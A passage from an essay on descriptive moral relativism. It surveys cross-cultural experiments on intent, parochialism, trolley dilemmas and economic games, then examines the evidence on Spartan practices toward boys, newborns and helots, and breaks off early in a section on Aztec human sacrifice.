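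The Yasawans distinguished self-defence from plain assault, which counts against the idea that they always pointed to the middle. The objection about strangers is harder to answer, because a Yasawan and a Californian who imagine different victims may disagree about the story without disagreeing about intentions. Barrett replied in the comments that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, and that the study was meant to measure differences and leave their explanation to later work.

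Some of that work has since appeared. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues report that another team also found that indigenous Fijians paid more attention to outcomes than to intentions, though they still judged a failed attempt to do harm as somewhat bad. Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies and found that strict liability, which holds people responsible for harm they cause regardless of intent, was common around the world. One ethnographer wrote, for instance, that a Nivkh clan in eastern Siberia had to avenge any killing, intentional or not, on the killer or another male of his clan.

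Curtin and colleagues explain the variation by kinship. Where people marry within a group of relatives, live among them and owe them support, they have little choice of partners, so they gain less from working out what kind of person somebody is. Judging by outcomes may also prevent quarrels over what someone meant. Across the ten societies, people in places with more intensive kinship gave less weight to intentions. But ten societies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in schools and courts between Los Angeles and Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that several Pacific societies discourage people from speculating about other people's minds. A Yasawan might then agree that intentions matter and still think it improper to guess at them.

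People can also ignore intent for one offence and take it seriously for others. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand that someone who acts in ignorance is less to blame. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people are considering both who is at fault and what incest threatens to do to society. Western law similarly fines drivers who did not notice they were speeding.

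### Wrongs far away, long ago or approved by a leader

A person's moral judgment may also depend on where and when an act took place. According to an influential theory by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, people everywhere treat moral rules differently from conventions. They think driving on the left is fine where the law requires it, but beating an innocent person is wrong in every place and time, whatever the authorities say. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, predicted instead that people would care less about distant wrongs. They reasoned that evolution would have favoured this tendency because condemning people takes time and makes enemies, and improves one's reputation mainly among neighbours.

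Researchers described seven wrongs to 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five small-scale societies. The wrongs were theft from a stranger, unprovoked wife-beating, injuring a friend over an accident, cheating in a market, spreading a false rumour, bribing a witness so that an innocent person was punished, and rape. Participants rated each act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that a leader had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad on average if they had happened long ago or far away. A leader's approval had a significant effect in four societies and a weaker one in the same direction in the other three.

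Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, used the same data to argue nearly the opposite. They counted individual answers and found that most had not softened. The table, calculated from their figures, shows the percentage of answers that softened, followed in brackets by the percentage that no longer called the act bad.

| Society | A leader approved | Long ago | Far away |
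|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 31 (12) | 41 (23) | 33 (16) |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 20 (6) | 22 (8) | 25 (8) |
| Karo Batak (Indonesia) | 30 (4) | 33 (9) | 37 (9) |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 31 (2) | 44 (11) | 43 (12) |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 17 (4) | 19 (3) | 18 (2) |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 25 (13) | 25 (14) | 27 (17) |
| California | 19 (14) | 19 (10) | 20 (11) |

Piazza and Sousa conclude that people who see an act as unjust generally consider it wrong everywhere. The minority who changed their minds may have imagined a justification that was not in the story. For example, they might have thought that a leader who approves of a man hitting his wife knows something about the case.

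Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only that people would condemn distant wrongs less, not that they would find them acceptable. They pointed out that if distance made no difference, about as many answers should have become harsher as milder. On average across the societies, people who softened their judgments outnumbered those who hardened them by more than four to one when a leader approved of the act, nine to one when it had happened long ago and eleven to one when it had happened far away. The effect also held in six of the seven societies when the researchers reduced every answer to "bad" or "not bad".

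The imbalance is good evidence of some effect, but part of it may come from the scale. Someone who starts at "extremely bad" cannot give a harsher answer the next time, so even careless changes would tend to make answers milder. The follow-up questions also came in the same order every time.

Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, corrected some of these weaknesses in a study of 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. They varied the order of the questions and used a nine-point scale on which 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral. The average ratings of the original acts were almost identical, 2.01 in Seoul and 1.98 in Los Angeles, although Koreans were much more likely to blame the situation than the wrongdoer's character. For acts in a distant society, the averages rose to 2.61 in Seoul and 2.23 in Los Angeles. A leader's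 approval raised the averages by similar amounts, to 2.38 in Seoul and 2.43 in Los Angeles. People therefore do seem to judge acts less harshly in these cases, but even the largest change, in Seoul's ratings of acts long ago, moved the average only about a fifth of the way to neutral.

Both sides in this dispute can claim some support. Most people in every society studied still called these acts bad whatever the time, place or leader's opinion, but a minority in every society condemned them less. Neither result fits the simple view that ordinary people are relativists, because a relativist would presumably want to know what the distant society thought of the act, and the question about distance left this out. Some participants may have guessed that people there approved. Fessler and colleagues doubt this, since people often imagine the past as more virtuous than the present, yet participants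 judged past wrongs more leniently.

### Killing one person to save five

Fessler and colleagues chose acts that almost everyone condemns. Researchers have also studied cases in which a widely shared rule against killing conflicts with the aim of saving lives. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected responses from 70,000 people to three such cases:

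- In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on it.
- In Footbridge, the man can stop the trolley only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path.

The numbers of people killed and saved are the same in each dilemma, but in Loop and Footbridge the victim's body saves the others, and in Footbridge the man also has to use force against the victim. On average across countries, 81% of people would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

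Approval of each sacrifice varied considerably between countries and was generally lower in Asia than in the West, though Asian countries also differed widely among themselves. Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan, which exaggerates the contrast, because Americans are among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person and the Chinese and Japanese are among the Asians least willing. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, cite approval rates for the basic trolley case of 81% in the United States, 63% in Russia and 52% in China. Countries agree that Footbridge is the hardest of the three cases to justify, but approval of pushing the man off the bridge averages 51% across countries, so whether a majority approves depends on the country.

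Awad and colleagues link approval to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. Among the countries with data, relational mobility correlated with approval at .67 for Switch, .56 for Loop and .64 for Footbridge. Other research has found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five, so voicing approval may be risky where friends are hard to replace. If this explanation is right, some of the difference between societies may be in what people are willing to say, though Awad and colleagues think the social pressure could also change what people believe.

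The participants were visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built to study what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable crashes. Of those who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. In the site's main experiment, published in 2018, countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. All three favoured saving more people and saving the young, but the strength of preference again varied, with the Eastern cluster favouring the young less strongly.

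Later research has mostly confirmed the order. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier American experiment in 45 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, reports that people in all 45 were more willing to divert the trolley than to push someone. Bago and colleagues found that using physical force made a sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. In the West, force mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. Evidence for this combined effect elsewhere was inconclusive, so people may share the same considerations but combine them differently. Individualism, often the first explanation offered for differences between East and West, was not strongly related to the answers.

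Awad and colleagues think the universal order reflects basic mental processes that do not depend on cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) accepts that the order is universal on current evidence, but objects that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for their explanation. People could also agree because every society teaches its members not to use physical violence against one another. The cause matters less for descriptive relativism than the agreement itself, although a taught norm could change more easily than a fixed feature of the mind.

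### The trolley problem outside the internet

Awad and colleagues' study did not include people who could not read or had no internet connection. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, posed the trolley problem in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers. Because trolleys are unfamiliar there, they also wrote versions about stampeding cattle. In one, a man can close a gate to turn the herd away from five people and towards one. In another, he can push someone off a fence into the herd's path.

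Villagers were more willing than people in almost any country in the larger study to sacrifice one person. About 94% would divert the trolley and about 94% would close the gate, while 78% would push someone in the trolley version and 62% in the cattle version. Fewer people would push, as is usual, but the difference was statistically significant only in the cattle version. When 120 villagers later rated how good or bad these acts were, they rated pushing only slightly lower, and the difference could have been due to chance.

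Their answers were not very stable, so the exact percentages warrant caution. Among the 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, the share refusing to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%.

In the later study, 86% of participants volunteered at least one comment, and most of the comments were about the number of lives. Some mentioned consequences that a Western student might not think of. One person said that burying five people is a lot of work for the community, another that the Mayangna are few and cannot spare five, and another that many children would be left without support. In a follow-up discussion, four villagers agreed that one should always save the larger number, but also that they would not close the gate if the single victim were a woman.

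Western and Russian participants in Arutyunova and colleagues' study judged it worse to cause a death by acting than by failing to act. The villagers departed from the usual pattern in this one respect. Winking and Koster asked them about a man who could either call someone into the path of the cattle or keep quiet as that person walked into it. They rated the two about equally, and so did people in a Maya community in Mexico in an earlier study. Some societies seem to give hardly any weight to the difference between acting and failing to act. But the Maya rated both ways of sacrificing the person as equally bad, while the Nicaraguan villagers rated both as equally good.

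Winking and Koster mention the suggestion that people in close-knit communities imagine the characters as friends or relatives, whom they have a duty to help as well as not to harm. This might explain why they judge silence and action the same way, but not why one community approves of both and the other approves of neither.

A study of the Yali, who farm in the highlands of Indonesian Papua, found the lowest willingness to sacrifice one person reported up to that time. The researchers thought the Yali largely feared that the victim's relatives would try to avenge him. If one killing is likely to lead to several more, letting five people die in an accident may result in fewer deaths. The Yali and the Nicaraguans might therefore care equally about saving lives but give opposite answers because they expect different consequences. Even when experimenters tell everyone the same story, they cannot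 easily stop people from assuming the consequences they would expect in their own lives.

### Dividing money with a stranger

Participants in economic games play for real money, so they have to give some up to be fair or to punish unfairness, which they don't have to do when answering questions about imaginary dilemmas. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another, and neither learns who the other is. If the second player accepts, both receive their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, she would accept any amount above zero, and the first player would offer almost nothing. University students in rich countries usually offer 40 to 50%, and often refuse offers below about 20%.

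Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this and similar games in 15 small-scale societies, usually with stakes of at least a day's wages, and reported the results in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). Purely selfish behaviour was not the norm in any of the societies. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to well over half in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Average offers vary far less among students in industrial countries.

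People also differed in what they would refuse. The Machiguenga accepted nearly everything, including offers that most students would consider insulting. The Hadza made low offers and often rejected them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. In those societies, accepting a large gift, even an unrequested one, puts the receiver in debt to the giver and may lower his standing. So a student who refuses 10% may be protesting against unfairness, while an Au villager who refuses 60% may be avoiding an obligation. These motives differ in kind as well as strength, because a more generous offer can make someone who wants to avoid an obligation more likely to refuse.

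Average offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where making a living required cooperation outside the family. These two features explained a substantial part of the differences between societies. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules, whereas a Machiguenga family can produce most of what it needs alone. Players' wealth, age or sex did not consistently predict how they played, which suggests that they were applying local rules about sharing. For example, when the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, played a different game about paying into a common fund, they named it after *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as schools.

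An offer in this game is an uncertain measure of a person's values, because someone might offer half out of fairness or out of fear that the second player will refuse a lower offer. The dictator game removes that fear by giving the second player no choice. Henrich and another group of colleagues (2010) included it in a further study of 15 populations, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. People who bought more of their food still gave more, as did those who belonged to a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. The researchers argue that markets and large religions spread norms of fairness towards strangers. Their data show an association, and fair-minded communities may also find it easier to trade.

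If the explanation is right, the games measure whom people feel obliged to share with as much as how fair they are. The other player is anonymous, and the person making the offer owes them nothing in particular. A Machiguenga man who offers a stranger a quarter of the money may be much more generous to his brother. Low offers are therefore weak evidence that a society does not value sharing, and better evidence that its rules about sharing barely apply to anonymous partners.

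### Punishing people who give the most

The strangest result comes from a game in which people can punish each other. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran it with students in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Muscat and Chengdu. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens, worth real money, and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. If all four contributed everything, each would finish with 32 tokens. If three contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the three would finish with 24 each and the fourth with 44.

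The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay one token to take three away from someone. Students in every city punished free riders, those who contributed less than they did, with broadly similar severity. Some students also punished those who had contributed as much as themselves or more. This was rare in cities such as Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne, but common in Muscat and Athens, where students punished generous contributors about as heavily as free riders.

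It had a large effect on cooperation. When players could punish each other, the average contribution was about 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston and about 6 in Athens, though the players in both cities were students with the same instructions and incentives.

Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment of generous contributors was more common where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They also found signs of revenge. Players could not see who had punished them, but might suspect the high contributors and punish them in return in the next round. Some players may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others, or may have resented people who made them look selfish. The study compared only 16 cities, which also differ in religion, wealth and history, so it cannot show which of these causes matters most.

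The punishment of low contributors follows the pattern of most of the earlier experiments, in which people share a reaction and differ mainly in its strength. The punishment of high contributors breaks that pattern, because people in one city approve of or ignore the same generous act that people in another punish. This would be strong evidence for descriptive relativism if the punishers thought generosity was wrong. But the researchers recorded what people did, not what they thought was right, and someone taking revenge on a suspected enemy need not believe that the enemy was wrong to contribute. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographies and found no society that condemned people for reciprocating. People in different cities may well agree about the value of cooperation and still treat those who cooperate very differently.

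## Sparta

Sparta was a city in southern Greece that had the most feared army in the Greek world for much of the fifth and early fourth centuries BC. Its full citizens, the Spartiates, were a small minority of the people under its rule. Helots, unfree labourers tied to the land, farmed for them in Laconia, the region around the city, and in conquered Messenia to the west. The helots did the work that slaves did elsewhere in Greece. The Center for Hellenic Studies notes in *Now Available Online* that this left the Spartiates free to be full-time warriors. The free inhabitants of the surrounding towns, the perioeci, had no share in government. Power lay with two kings, a council of elders and five ephors, magistrates who served for a year.

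Greek writers agreed that the Spartans honoured courage and obedience above almost everything else. Sparta's reputation for alien morals comes from these writers' accounts of how it treated boys, newborns and helots.

### Who described Sparta

Apart from some early poetry, no Spartan's account of Spartan life survives. The fullest description from the period is Xenophon's *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians*. Xenophon was an Athenian who marched with the Spartans, went into exile and lived for years on an estate that Sparta had given him, according to a biographical note to his *Hellenica*. In *Towards a New Text of Xenophon's Lakedaimonion Politeia*, Shipley (2026) remarks that some passages make one suspect Xenophon of inventing myths for propaganda, since no real society could run exactly as he describes.

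Many of the best-known stories come from the *Life of Lycurgus* by the biographer Plutarch, who wrote around AD 100, when Sparta was a town in the Roman empire. Lycurgus was the lawgiver whom Greeks credited with Sparta's institutions, and Plutarch begins by warning that "nothing can be said which is not disputed" about him. Plutarch had read older books that are now lost, so his account has some value as evidence, but he also admired his subject.

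Admirers tended to exaggerate how strange Sparta was, because a city like all the others could not have served as a model. They also had little interest in most of its inhabitants. The historian Bret Devereaux (2023), in *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023*, observes that many elite Greeks thought Sparta splendid, at least in theory, although it must have been a terrible place for most people who lived there. No helot left a description of it. Alcock, in *Researching the Helots*, calls the helots a "Rorschach test" for scholars, who have had so little evidence that they could interpret it as they liked.

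### Boys who stole their food

According to Plutarch, the state took boys from their families at age seven and put them in companies under older youths. The boys learned only as much reading and writing as they needed. From age twelve they had one cloak a year and no tunic, and they slept on rushes they had broken off by hand. Xenophon adds that they went barefoot and that any citizen could give them orders and punish them. If a boy complained to his father that another father had whipped him, it was a disgrace for his own father not to whip him again.

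The boys also got less food than they wanted and were allowed to steal more, but those who were caught were whipped. Xenophon explains that the Spartans encouraged theft but punished the boys for stealing badly, as any teacher punishes a pupil who does a task badly. A thief has to stay awake at night, deceive people, lie in wait and use spies, and Xenophon says the lawgiver wanted soldiers who could do these things.

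Sparta's permission to steal was narrow. In the Greek text that Shipley prefers, Lycurgus allowed boys to steal "certain things" that relieved their hunger. Plutarch describes them taking vegetables from gardens and food from the men's dining halls. The owners were largely citizens who had probably been through the same training and who, according to Xenophon, could use one another's servants when they needed to. By agreeing to let boys take their food, they made an exception to their rule about property, much as a boxing club makes an exception to the rule against hitting people. Nothing in Xenophon or Plutarch suggests that a grown Spartan could rob his neighbour.

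The harshness of the training is harder to measure. Plutarch tells of a boy who hid a stolen fox under his cloak and let it tear out his bowels rather than be found out. He finds the story believable because he had seen youths die under the lash at the altar of Artemis Orthia. But he saw this about five centuries after Sparta's height, when the town was under Roman rule, so the ritual is poor evidence for classical Sparta. Xenophon does mention boys stealing cheeses from the same altar while others whipped them, although his translator suspects that a later writer added the sentence.

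Spartan marriage customs may reflect a larger difference in values. Xenophon reports that a man who wanted children but no wife could have them with another man's wife if he persuaded her husband. (Most manuscripts have a word that would make this compulsory, but Shipley argues that the correct reading is "lawful".) Plutarch, who like Xenophon does not mention asking the woman, explains that Lycurgus regarded sons as the common property of the state and thought sexual jealousy foolish.

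### The inspection of newborns

The most famous Spartan practice, the killing of unfit newborns, is also the least certain. Plutarch writes that a father had to bring his newborn to the elders of his tribe, who told him to rear it if it was sturdy. If it was "ill-born and deformed", they sent it to the Apothetae, a chasm at the foot of Mount Taygetus, believing that its life would benefit neither itself nor the state. The Inuit parents whom Rachels describes made the decision themselves, under the pressure of hunger, whereas in Plutarch's account officials made it and considered the good of the city.

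No earlier writer describes this inspection. Rees, in *Did the Spartans throw babies down mountains?*, points out that Xenophon does not mention it, although he discusses at length how the Spartans tried to produce healthy children. Xenophon admired Sparta and might have left out something embarrassing, but it is not clear that this would have embarrassed him. Plato, in the *Republic*, has the rulers of his ideal city secretly dispose of defective infants, and Aristotle recommends something similar in the *Politics*. Rees takes their proposals as a sign that no real city had such a law. Plutarch, or the writers he relied on, may also have attributed the philosophers' idea to Sparta.

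The archaeological evidence against the story is weaker than news reports suggest. The anthropologist Theodoros Pitsios studied bones from a pit near Sparta and, according to Medindia's *Spartans Never Discarded Deformed Babies In An Apothetes*, found the remains of 46 men aged about 18 to 35 but no newborns. But archaeologists have tentatively identified this pit as the Kaiadas, where the Spartans threw prisoners and criminals. If the Apothetae was somewhere else, the absence of infants from the Kaiadas does not show whether the Spartans left infants at the Apothetae.

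*Disability and Infanticide in Ancient Greece* (Sneed, 2021) argues that killing disabled infants was neither required by law nor typical anywhere in Greece, and that parents, midwives and doctors often went to great lengths to keep them alive. *Did the ancient Romans really abandon people with disabilities?* (Moss, 2025) describes some of the evidence, including a well in Athens that held the remains of more than 450 infants. One had stunted limbs but was buried no differently from the others. Another had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the skull, and lived for six to eight months, during which somebody must have given it more and more care. Sneed also cites spouted feeding bottles, which may have been for babies with cleft palates, according to *Did the Ancient Greeks Practice Infanticide?* (Archaeology, 2021).

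This is good evidence about Greek parents in general, but Athens was the city Greeks most often contrasted with Sparta. The best-known counterexample from Sparta is Agesilaus, whom the Spartans made king around 397 BC although he was lame. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that an opponent cited an oracle warning Sparta to beware of a "lame kingship". Agesilaus's ally Lysander replied that the god must have meant a king who was not of royal blood, rather than one who got a sprain. The passage leaves open whether Agesilaus was born lame, so it cannot show that he survived an inspection.

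The official inspection is probably a legend, but the moral difference remains without it. Greeks did abandon some unwanted infants, and Moss suggests they did so mainly for economic reasons. Two of the most careful moral thinkers in Greece also wanted a state to do deliberately what Plutarch said Sparta had done. Their proposals are firmer evidence of what some educated Greeks considered acceptable than Plutarch's story is of what the Spartans did.

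### Killing helots

The evidence that Spartans killed helots as a matter of policy is much better. Plutarch describes the krypteia, or "secret service", in which magistrates sent the most sensible young warriors into the countryside with daggers and basic supplies. They hid by day, and at night came down to the roads and killed every helot they caught. They often also went through the fields and killed the strongest helots working there.

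Plutarch cites Aristotle for the claim that Lycurgus created the krypteia, so reports of it go back at least to the fourth century BC. Plato mentions it earlier, in the *Laws*, but only as an exercise in endurance in which young men wandered the country barefoot in winter. He doesn't mention killing. The institution may have changed, or Plato may have left out the worst part. Plutarch probably exaggerates its scale, because young men who killed every helot they met at night would soon have damaged the workforce that fed them.

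Thucydides, in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, describes one massacre of helots. The Spartans invited the helots to pick out those who had fought best against the enemy, and promised to free them. About 2,000 men put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. Soon afterwards the Spartans "did away with them", and nobody knew how each man died. The Spartans had made the offer as a test, reasoning that the first men to claim their freedom would have the most spirit and be the most likely to rebel.

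Thucydides was an Athenian who lived through the war with Sparta and commanded forces in it. He is the most careful historian of the period, but he names no informant for the massacre, which he says was secret. In Charles Foster Smith's 1919 translation, the Spartans "had once" killed the helots, which leaves the date open. Thucydides tells the story while explaining why Sparta sent 700 helots to fight in northern Greece in 424 BC. Paradiso (2017), in *Spartan Suspicions and the Massacre, Again*, finds it suspicious that the massacre and the sending of the 700 should coincide. But she also considers how the Spartans could have killed so many, and suggests that they may have divided the men into groups and used several chasms. Plutarch repeats the story but took it from Thucydides, so he is not an independent source.

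Even if the number is wrong, a well-informed contemporary found the story believable. In it, the Spartans choose their victims for courage, the quality they honoured most in one another.

### Values the Spartans shared with other Greeks

Plutarch, citing Aristotle again, also reports that the ephors formally declared war on the helots every year when they took office, "in order that there might be no impiety in slaying them". Greeks believed that a killer brought religious pollution on himself and his city, but that killing an enemy in war did not. If Aristotle's explanation is correct, the Spartans thought that killing a helot without such a declaration would offend the gods. They therefore did not consider helots mere animals, which could be killed without declaring war.

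This explanation may be Aristotle's own guess at the purpose of an old ritual. Fear of pollution also differs from concern for the victim, since a person can dread the gods' anger without thinking he has wronged anybody. The declaration shows that the Spartans recognised a rule against killing, but it also made the killing easier by giving them an easy way round that rule.

The Spartans once led some helots out of the temple of Poseidon at Taenarus, where they had taken refuge, and killed them. Thucydides reports that the Spartans believed the great earthquake that later struck their city was a punishment for this. Greeks everywhere believed that a god protected people who took refuge at his altar, and the Spartans evidently thought this applied to helots too. But the violation of the temple was what troubled them, and there is no sign that they expected punishment for killing helots in the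 fields.

Among themselves, the Spartans upheld cooperative values that most societies would recognise, such as bravery and respect for superiors. Plutarch tells of a Spartan who saw men sitting on stools in a privy and said he hoped never to sit where he could not give up his seat to an elder. He also writes that the Spartans stopped chasing a beaten enemy once they were safe themselves, because they thought it ignoble and "unworthy of a Hellene" to cut down men who had given up. He adds that this restraint was useful as well as noble.

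The Spartans also argued about justice in the same terms as other Greeks. In *Thucydides' Sparta*, Hadley (2014) describes how the Spartans condemned Athens's empire as unjust, while the Athenians implied that this was hypocrisy. An accusation of hypocrisy makes sense only if both sides accept the standard that one is failing to meet.

### What the shared values do not explain

A defender of universal values might say that the Spartans held ordinary values but lived in unusual circumstances. Thucydides attributes the massacre to their fear of the helots' "numbers and obstinacy", and writes that the need to guard against helots had always governed Spartan policy. Nearly every society permits killing in self-defence, and the Spartans were badly outnumbered.

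Fear explains why the Spartans killed helots, but not why they thought themselves entitled to keep them. The Inuit did not choose to live where food was scarce, but the Spartans were in danger because they held another people in bondage. They could have reduced the danger by freeing the helots, as they did with some who served in the army. To go on killing the rest, they had to value the helots' lives and freedom far less than their own leisure and security.

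Other treatment of the helots had even less to do with safety. Plutarch writes that the Spartans forced helots to drink too much strong wine and brought them into the dining halls to show young men what drunkenness was like. They also made the helots perform vulgar songs and dances, and kept the nobler kind for themselves. Many peoples value moderation, but the Spartans taught it to their young men by humiliating people whose dignity did not matter to them.

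The other large difference is how highly the Spartans ranked war and the city. Xenophon praises Lycurgus for punishing cowardice and the neglect of virtue at least as heavily as enslavement, fraud and robbery. Lycurgus reasoned that those crimes injure only their victims, while cowards and people who neglect virtue betray the whole state. Most people today would also think less of a soldier who deserted his comrades, but few would consider cowardice as bad as enslaving someone. According to Plutarch, Spartan songs mostly called those who had died for the city blessed and described the miserable lives of cowards. It is not obvious that correcting any of the Spartans' factual beliefs would have changed this ranking, although a long peace might have.

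### Greek critics

Many Greeks thought the Spartans had the ranking wrong. In Book 2 of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle endorses Plato's complaint that the whole Spartan constitution aimed at one part of virtue, the soldier's. As a result, he says, the Spartans were secure at war but declined after winning an empire, because they knew nothing of the arts of peace. He also accuses them of valuing the prizes of virtue above virtue itself.

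Aristotle and the Spartans both accepted courage, justice and moderation as virtues, but they disagreed about what courage was for and how much it should count beside the others. A value survey could easily have missed this disagreement.

Aristotle's other criticisms suggest that Spartans often failed to live by their own ideals. Plutarch describes equal plots of land and a people cured of the desire for wealth, but Aristotle describes ephors and elders who took bribes, citizens who avoided taxes, and land that had passed to a few owners, with women holding nearly two-fifths of it. Those too poor to contribute to the common meals lost their citizenship. He writes that the territory could have supported 30,000 infantry, but that the number of citizens fell below 1,000. Some of this may reflect Sparta's decline by Aristotle's time, and his complaints about the freedom of Spartan women reflect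 his own views of how women should live. Still, his account makes it hard to treat Plutarch's austere warriors as typical.

Aristotle's criticism of how Sparta handled the helots is mostly practical. He writes that they were always lying in wait for Spartan misfortunes, and that serfs become insolent if treated gently and plot against their masters if treated harshly. He concludes that the Spartans had not found the best way to manage them. He does not object to bondage itself, which he defends elsewhere in the *Politics* for those he considers slaves by nature.

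Some Greeks went further and, according to Aristotle, thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust. Plato remarks in the *Laws* that hardly any institution in Greece was as controversial as helotage. After a Theban invasion freed Messenia in 369 BC, the orator Alcidamas defended its people by saying that god had left everyone free and nature had made nobody a slave. Plutarch calls the krypteia abominable. He refuses to believe that a man as mild as Lycurgus could have created it, and suggests that the cruelties began only after the earthquake of 464 BC. This is a weak argument about dates, but it shows that an ancient admirer of Sparta could be as appalled by the killings as a modern reader.

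### What the helots thought

We know the helots' opinions only from what others reported of their actions. After the earthquake of 464 BC, helots and Messenians revolted together, devastated the countryside and, according to Plutarch, put the city in the greatest danger. Around 397 BC the ephors learned of a plot led by Cinadon, a free man who was not a full citizen. Xenophon reports that Cinadon took a man to the market-place and had him count the Spartiates. The man counted a king, the ephors, the elders and about forty others. Cinadon called everyone else there, more than 4,000 people, allies. He claimed that helots, freedmen, poorer Spartans and perioeci could not hide that they would gladly eat the Spartiates raw. When the ephors asked him why he had plotted, he said he wished to be inferior to no one in Sparta.

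The remark about eating Spartiates comes from an informer's report of a conspirator's boast. Welwei (2004), reviewing *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia*, finds the remark as unbelievable as Aristotle's claim that the helots were always lying in wait. Helots also served in Sparta's army, and there is too little evidence to tell how most of them felt in ordinary years. In *Spartiates, Helots and the Direction of the Agrarian Economy*, Hodkinson draws comparisons with other systems of unfree labour because ancient writers recorded little about how helots and their masters dealt with each other.

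One of Plutarch's anecdotes shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. When the Thebans invaded in 369 BC, they ordered some captured helots to sing the songs of Sparta's great poets. The helots refused, saying that their masters did not allow it. They may have accepted the Spartans' view of what was fit for a helot, or they may have feared that the Spartans would punish them once the Thebans left.

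## The Aztecs

Aztec priests killed people because they believed the gods required it, whereas the Spartans, if Aristotle was right, declared war on the helots so that they could kill them without offending the gods.

In debates about relativism, "the Aztecs" mainly means the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, an island city where Mexico City now stands. They settled in the Valley of Mexico around 1300 and, with two allied cities, eventually took tribute from much of the region. *Mass Murder or Religious Homicide?* (Dodds Pennock, 2012) describes a city of at least 200,000 people, about four times the size of London or Seville, with appeal courts and schooling for every boy and girl. Hernán Cortés and his Indigenous allies captured the city in 1521. Serious Science notes that the Maya and the people of Teotihuacan practised human sacrifice long before the Mexica, and neighbouring cities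 practised it too.

### Who died and when

Historians know the ceremonies mainly from the *Florentine Codex*, an account of Aztec life in twelve books. The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled it after the conquest, with help from elders and students who spoke Nahuatl, the Aztec language.

Many of the victims were men captured in war. In *Aztecs*, Clendinnen (1991) describes how four priests held a captive's limbs over a stone at the top of a pyramid while a fifth cut open his chest with a flint knife, pulled out the heart and raised it to the sun. The body then rolled down the steps.

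Other victims, many of them slaves, represented gods. For the festival of Toxcatl, a man lived for a year as the god Tezcatlipoca, with servants and several wives. Nobody could refuse him anything. On the last day he climbed the temple and was sacrificed at a moment he chose.

The priests also killed small children for Tlaloc, the rain god, in the first months of the ritual year. The children had to have a double cowlick and a particular birth date, and the priests bought them from their mothers, perhaps sometimes against the mothers' will. They paraded the children in litters before cutting their throats. The crowd wept, and people took the children's tears as a sign of rain. Sahagún wrote that the parents gave up their children in great sorrow.

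Clendinnen thinks these children were the only victims who were certainly Mexica, and that nearly all the others were outsiders. Many scholars instead believe that the slaves who represented gods were mostly local people who had repeatedly broken their contracts. This matters because killing one's neighbours suggests different limits to moral concern than killing only strangers does.

Dodds Pennock counted 87 instances of sacrifice in one round of the festivals described in the codex, about one every four days. Most involved one to five victims. The largest killings marked rare events, such as the installation of a ruler or the dedication of a temple.

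### How many people died

Figures for the number of people sacrificed at the dedication of the Great Temple in 1487 range from 4,000 to 80,400. The highest appears in two texts from the 1570s, one by the friar Diego Durán, and would require fourteen killings a minute for four days and nights. A painted manuscript from a few decades after the conquest gives 20,000 in Aztec number signs, but whoever added the Spanish note beside them misread this as 4,000. The demographer Sherburne Cook allowed two minutes for each killing and calculated a maximum of about 14,100.

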